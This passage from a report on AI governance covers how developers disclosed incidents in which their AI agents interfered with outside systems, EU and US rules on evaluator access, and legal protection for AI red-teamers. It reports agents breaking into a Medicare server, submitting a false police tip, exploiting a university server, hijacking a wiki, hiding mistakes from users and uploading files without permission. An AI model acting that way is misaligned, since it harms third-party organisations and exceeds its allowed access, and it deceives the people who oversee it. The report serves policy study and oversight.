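The process is therefore likely to fail at different points for open and closed models. Customers of a closed model have to trust that the provider's repair works. Those who run an open model can check the repair themselves, but someone has to install it on every copy.

### When only the developer knows

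Coordinated disclosure assumes that an outsider has found a flaw and needs to tell the company. In 2026, however, several developers themselves held the records showing that their AI agents had interfered with other organisations' computer systems during internal work.

The most serious of these cases in Australia involved Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, the agent found a way to run commands without a password on the server behind Medicare's public statistics site. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

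OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, at an inbox for public reports of security problems. Nobody at the agency saw the message for nearly 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

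In a less serious case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model used a Philadelphia police website to send a tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember someone who matched "the description", but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

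| | Medicare site (OpenAI) | Police tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer discovered it | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Developer told the organisation affected | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time before discovery | At most 54 days | 72 days |
| Time from discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 9 days |

The total delays were almost the same but had different causes. Anthropic took longer to notice its incident and then told the police fairly quickly. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it sent the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts". It's reasonable to check a finding before raising an alarm, but the Medicare site had a flaw that let strangers run commands on its server, and a short early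 warning would have let its operators, the only people who could fix it, start sooner.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to how OpenAI gave notice as well as to the delay. An outside researcher would normally email the public inbox, but OpenAI's own agent had broken in, so the agency needed to know that it was dealing with a breach as well as a vulnerability. The government shares some of the blame. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* quotes the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, as saying that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The review that Albanese announced will also examine why government systems didn't detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

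The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records but no reason to look for it until Anthropic told them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic disclosed other cases at the same time, including one in which a model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. It withheld most of the affected organisations' names at their request, to protect their systems. This is a fair reason, but withholding the names prevents outsiders from asking those organisations whether they agree that the impact was minimal.

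OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case in which a model behaved contrary to its instructions or safety constraints. The company's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. These include incidents that affect another organisation, for which OpenAI says it will try to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

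The slowest track therefore covers the cases where outsiders have the most at stake. There can be good reasons to delay publication. For example, publicly describing the Medicare flaw before it was repaired would have encouraged more intrusions. But these reasons don't justify waiting to tell the victim privately. A framework could set a short deadline for private notice and a longer one for publication, much as coordinated disclosure does for flaws that outsiders find.

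The framework also lets OpenAI decide which incidents count. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it. After Reuters reported the episode, OpenAI said it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

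The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI says the industry has no common standard for such disclosures and hopes its framework will be a first step towards one.

OpenAI's first six reports described models that hid mistakes from users, uploaded files to the internet without permission and wrote instructions for later versions of themselves. The company warned that these cases don't show how often its models misbehave and are not a full account of the incidents it knows about. The tester of the shop's chatbot could report 14 failures in 200 trials, but for incidents inside a company, outsiders know neither the number of failures nor the number of runs. They therefore can't tell whether a growing list of reports means that the models are getting worse or that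 the company is looking harder.

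## What does the law require developers to show, and does it protect those who test?

Outsiders know about most incidents and evaluations inside AI companies only because the developers chose to share them. Some laws now require developers to disclose more, mainly to regulators. People who test a system without an invitation have gained much less from the law.

### What the European Union can demand

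The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies offer in the Union. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested each model, including the test results, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. They must also describe the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build products on it. The only document the article makes them publish is a summary of the training content.

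On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Article 91 lets it request the documentation and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from one of the most advanced models), it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

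Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, makes clear that evaluators can also ask for access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. They can have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This is white-box access, which no outside evaluator of a closed model is known to have had. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. If the provider actually does so, the test questions would stay secret without a secure enclave.

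The final text keeps the employee-level access that the trade association BSA had objected to, but requires it to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A provider and the Commission could easily disagree about what is appropriate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the past 12 months. This precaution is sensible and doesn't automatically exclude those who have. But it may make the best-qualified candidates harder to appoint, because evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research gained much of their experience through agreements with developers.

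The public may not learn much from these evaluations. The regulation protects business secrets that the Commission obtains in its proceedings, so a case could end in a fine without outsiders seeing all the evidence. The Commission may also use its powers sparingly. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves formal requests for cases where these aren't enough.

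### What open models are excused from

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the description for other companies. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* adds that they can't charge for the model, even indirectly by selling a second licence to some users, so models that limit commercial use would probably not qualify.

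The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the most capable open-weight models have the same duties as closed ones. Developers of smaller models can substitute openness for documentation. This works for questions that outsiders can answer by running the model, but the weights don't show how the developer tested it or what the tests found.

### "Appropriate" access in the Code of Practice

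The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it must prove compliance another way. The European Commission lists 21 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

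The safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or they search early and can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, output probabilities and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get the information they need, such as the system prompt and earlier test results. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission.

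The Code repeatedly qualifies these promises with "as appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing the risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't specify what a developer should provide. They suggest that the three standards correspond to their three access levels: best practices to black-box access, the state of the art to grey-box access, and more innovative processes to white-box access.

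This is Charnock and colleagues' reading, not the Commission's, and a lot depends on which standard applies. The Code defines best practice as whatever providers of such models accept as best, so if they all gave evaluators very little access, that could count as best practice. But the Code also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, and Charnock and colleagues' reading of that requirement would seem to call for grey-box access in most cases.

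### State laws and federal bills in the United States

No American law gives outside evaluators comparable access. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to publish information and report incidents. Bills in Congress would go further.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Scrutiny by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes how far they used outside evaluators |
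| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar publications, overseen by a new state office |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised; not law | Annual independent audits of large developers, and continuing assessment of the very largest by licensed organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; not law | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

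A developer can comply with California's SB 53 by stating that it used no outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York allows 72 hours. The EU Code's deadlines depend on the harm, and signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. Fines are much lower than in Europe, at up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but not outside testers. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

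The FRONTIER Act would give private auditors a permanent role. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced the bill in July and that it places more duties on larger developers. Under that version, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by amuse on X, auditors would check each year whether a large developer was following its own safety framework. For developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, licensed organisations would judge whether the framework itself was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including risk from models used only inside the company.

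The second question is more useful, since a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. It is also much harder to answer, and the commentary warns that if only a few organisations qualify, developers could wait months for an assessment. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has championed this approach, expects licensed verifiers to compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable. Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that private audits are enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

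The July bill would also have replaced state rules. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Neither the new version nor the other two bills would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

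Of the three, the SAFE AI Act seems to offer evaluators the closest view. They would work inside the companies, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, but a developer couldn't end the arrangement by withdrawing its consent. If Congress passed the bill, most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

### How terms of service deter testing

These laws mainly help regulators and the evaluators that governments or developers choose. Everyone else who tests a closed model does so as a customer, under the provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers in their scorecard restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage evaluation. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking by name, although it was among the most transparent companies in the study. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services for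 competing products, and a company could interpret that restriction to cover benchmarking.

In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under a clause of this kind, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, and a university or non-profit that sells no models has less reason to worry about such a clause. The figure of six out of nine therefore probably overstates how many developers would object to an independent audit.

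A provider can stop a test without suing anyone by closing the tester's account. A tester who sends a chatbot hundreds of requests for help with weapons looks much like a criminal. If an auditor plans 3,000 queries but loses the account after 300, having seen no failures, the auditor can only conclude that the failure rate is below about 1%. Completing all 3,000 without a failure would have lowered that limit to about 0.1%. The auditor could open another account, but that might also break the terms.

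### Anti-hacking and copyright law

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised, and companies can also sue under it. If a chatbot's terms forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, a tester who tries a jailbreak might appear to exceed their authorisation.

The Supreme Court made this reading harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people exceed their authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing the parts they may enter. Someone who types a jailbreak into an ordinary chat window is therefore probably safe from this charge. The tester who got a shop's chatbot to reveal the address on a second account is less clearly safe, because the chatbot retrieved data that was off limits to the first account, even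 though both accounts were the tester's own.

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice isn't looking for a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

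Copyright law causes a similar problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one covers good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another for testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also urged the Copyright Office to protect AI safety research.

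The Librarian rejected the request in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that an exemption would not have removed the obstacles, because they came from companies' control over their own platforms, including closing accounts, and not from section 1201. This is mildly reassuring about the copyright risk, but it gives testers no protection. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next set is due.

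### Proposals for a safe harbor

In March 2024, researchers published an open letter, signed by hundreds of people, asking AI companies for two kinds of safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it would promise not to close their accounts, or at least to allow an independent review of the decision. The technical promise may matter more, because testers are much more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

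*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposed a disclosure centre for AI flaws, also recommends that each company's programme for receiving flaw reports include legal protection for researchers. Researchers would follow standard rules of engagement, and the programmes would accept reports of many kinds of flaw besides security vulnerabilities.

Abraham and Bucknall propose putting the protection into regulation so that it doesn't depend on each company's goodwill. Their safe harbor would cover benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider within a set period and have no commercial aim. The last condition could exclude auditors who charge for their work.

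In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, which helps protect researchers under anti-hacking law, and agrees not to take legal action. The company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports researchers if someone else brings a claim against them over authorised work.

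HackerOne's safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a shop adopted it for a chatbot built on another company's model, a tester could examine the chatbot without fear of legal action from the shop, but the model's developer could still bring a claim. The shop would then have to support the tester, though it couldn't make the developer drop the claim. HackerOne also tells customers that adopting the safe harbor doesn't add to the products they have opened to testing.

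### Which developers have adopted one

HackerOne's announcement names no AI developer that has adopted the new safe harbor. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to opt in to this protection. HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers ordinary security research, is on by default for new programmes.

OpenAI and Anthropic run their own programmes, which CyberScoop describes as more tightly controlled. OpenAI selects outside testers by application and commissions their work, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability and who do no more than they need to prove it exists. They must notify Anthropic before publishing, which the company says is only to coordinate the timing. A study of political bias in Claude's answers would not obviously be covered.

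The broadest promise from leading developers is in the EU Code of Practice. After releasing a model with systemic risk, signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, either legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. This covers both of the protections that the open letter asked for. In return, evaluators must not:

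- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully
- use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public
- threaten anyone with their findings
- ignore the developer's published disclosure procedure, which can't normally hold up publication for more than 30 business days

The promise protects evaluators whom a developer gives access under its own criteria. A student who finds a flaw through an ordinary account doesn't seem to be covered and is still bound by the usual terms of service.

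### The worry about false claims of good faith

Under a safe harbor, someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to have been testing the safeguards, and the transcript might look the same either way. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason not to promise protection to everyone who says they are a researcher.

HackerOne bases protection on what testers do. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make systems safer, so extortion is never protected. If they are unsure whether something is allowed, they should ask first. The company whose system is being tested can't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards from research that qualified. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne only advises them to consult common best practices and doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

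Judging conduct afterwards works for lawsuits, because a court can review everything the tester did. It works less well for decisions about suspending accounts, because a criminal may already have harmful instructions from the model by the time anyone investigates. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", the paper published with the 2024 letter, therefore suggests that trusted bodies such as universities could vet testers in advance. Vetting would keep out most impostors, but also some of the independent hobbyists who find flaws. A company could protect the accounts of vetted testers and offer everyone else a quick, independent appeal after a suspension. Neither measure would shield anyone from prosecution for a real crime, since a company can only give up its own claims.

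### Testing downloaded weights

Most of these risks disappear when people test an open-weight model on their own computers. They have no account for the developer to close, and they don't enter anyone else's system, so anti-hacking law has little to apply to. They usually don't have to bypass a technical lock either, because the developer published the files for anyone to download. In the EU, testers who fine-tune a model take on the duties of a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

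The licence still applies, and how much it matters depends on the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, standard software licences that allow almost any use, including modification. Meta's terms for Llama 4 are much stricter. They forbid users to circumvent or remove its safety measures, which is what an auditor does when fine-tuning a model to see whether dangerous abilities remain. They also do not license its multimodal models, including Llama 4 Maverick, to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. An auditor in Paris can download the weights from a public website but has no licence to run them.

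Other laws, such as those against making sexual images of children, apply whatever the licence says. A tester who can't afford the hardware and uses a hosting company instead must also follow that company's terms of service. Together AI, for example, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".
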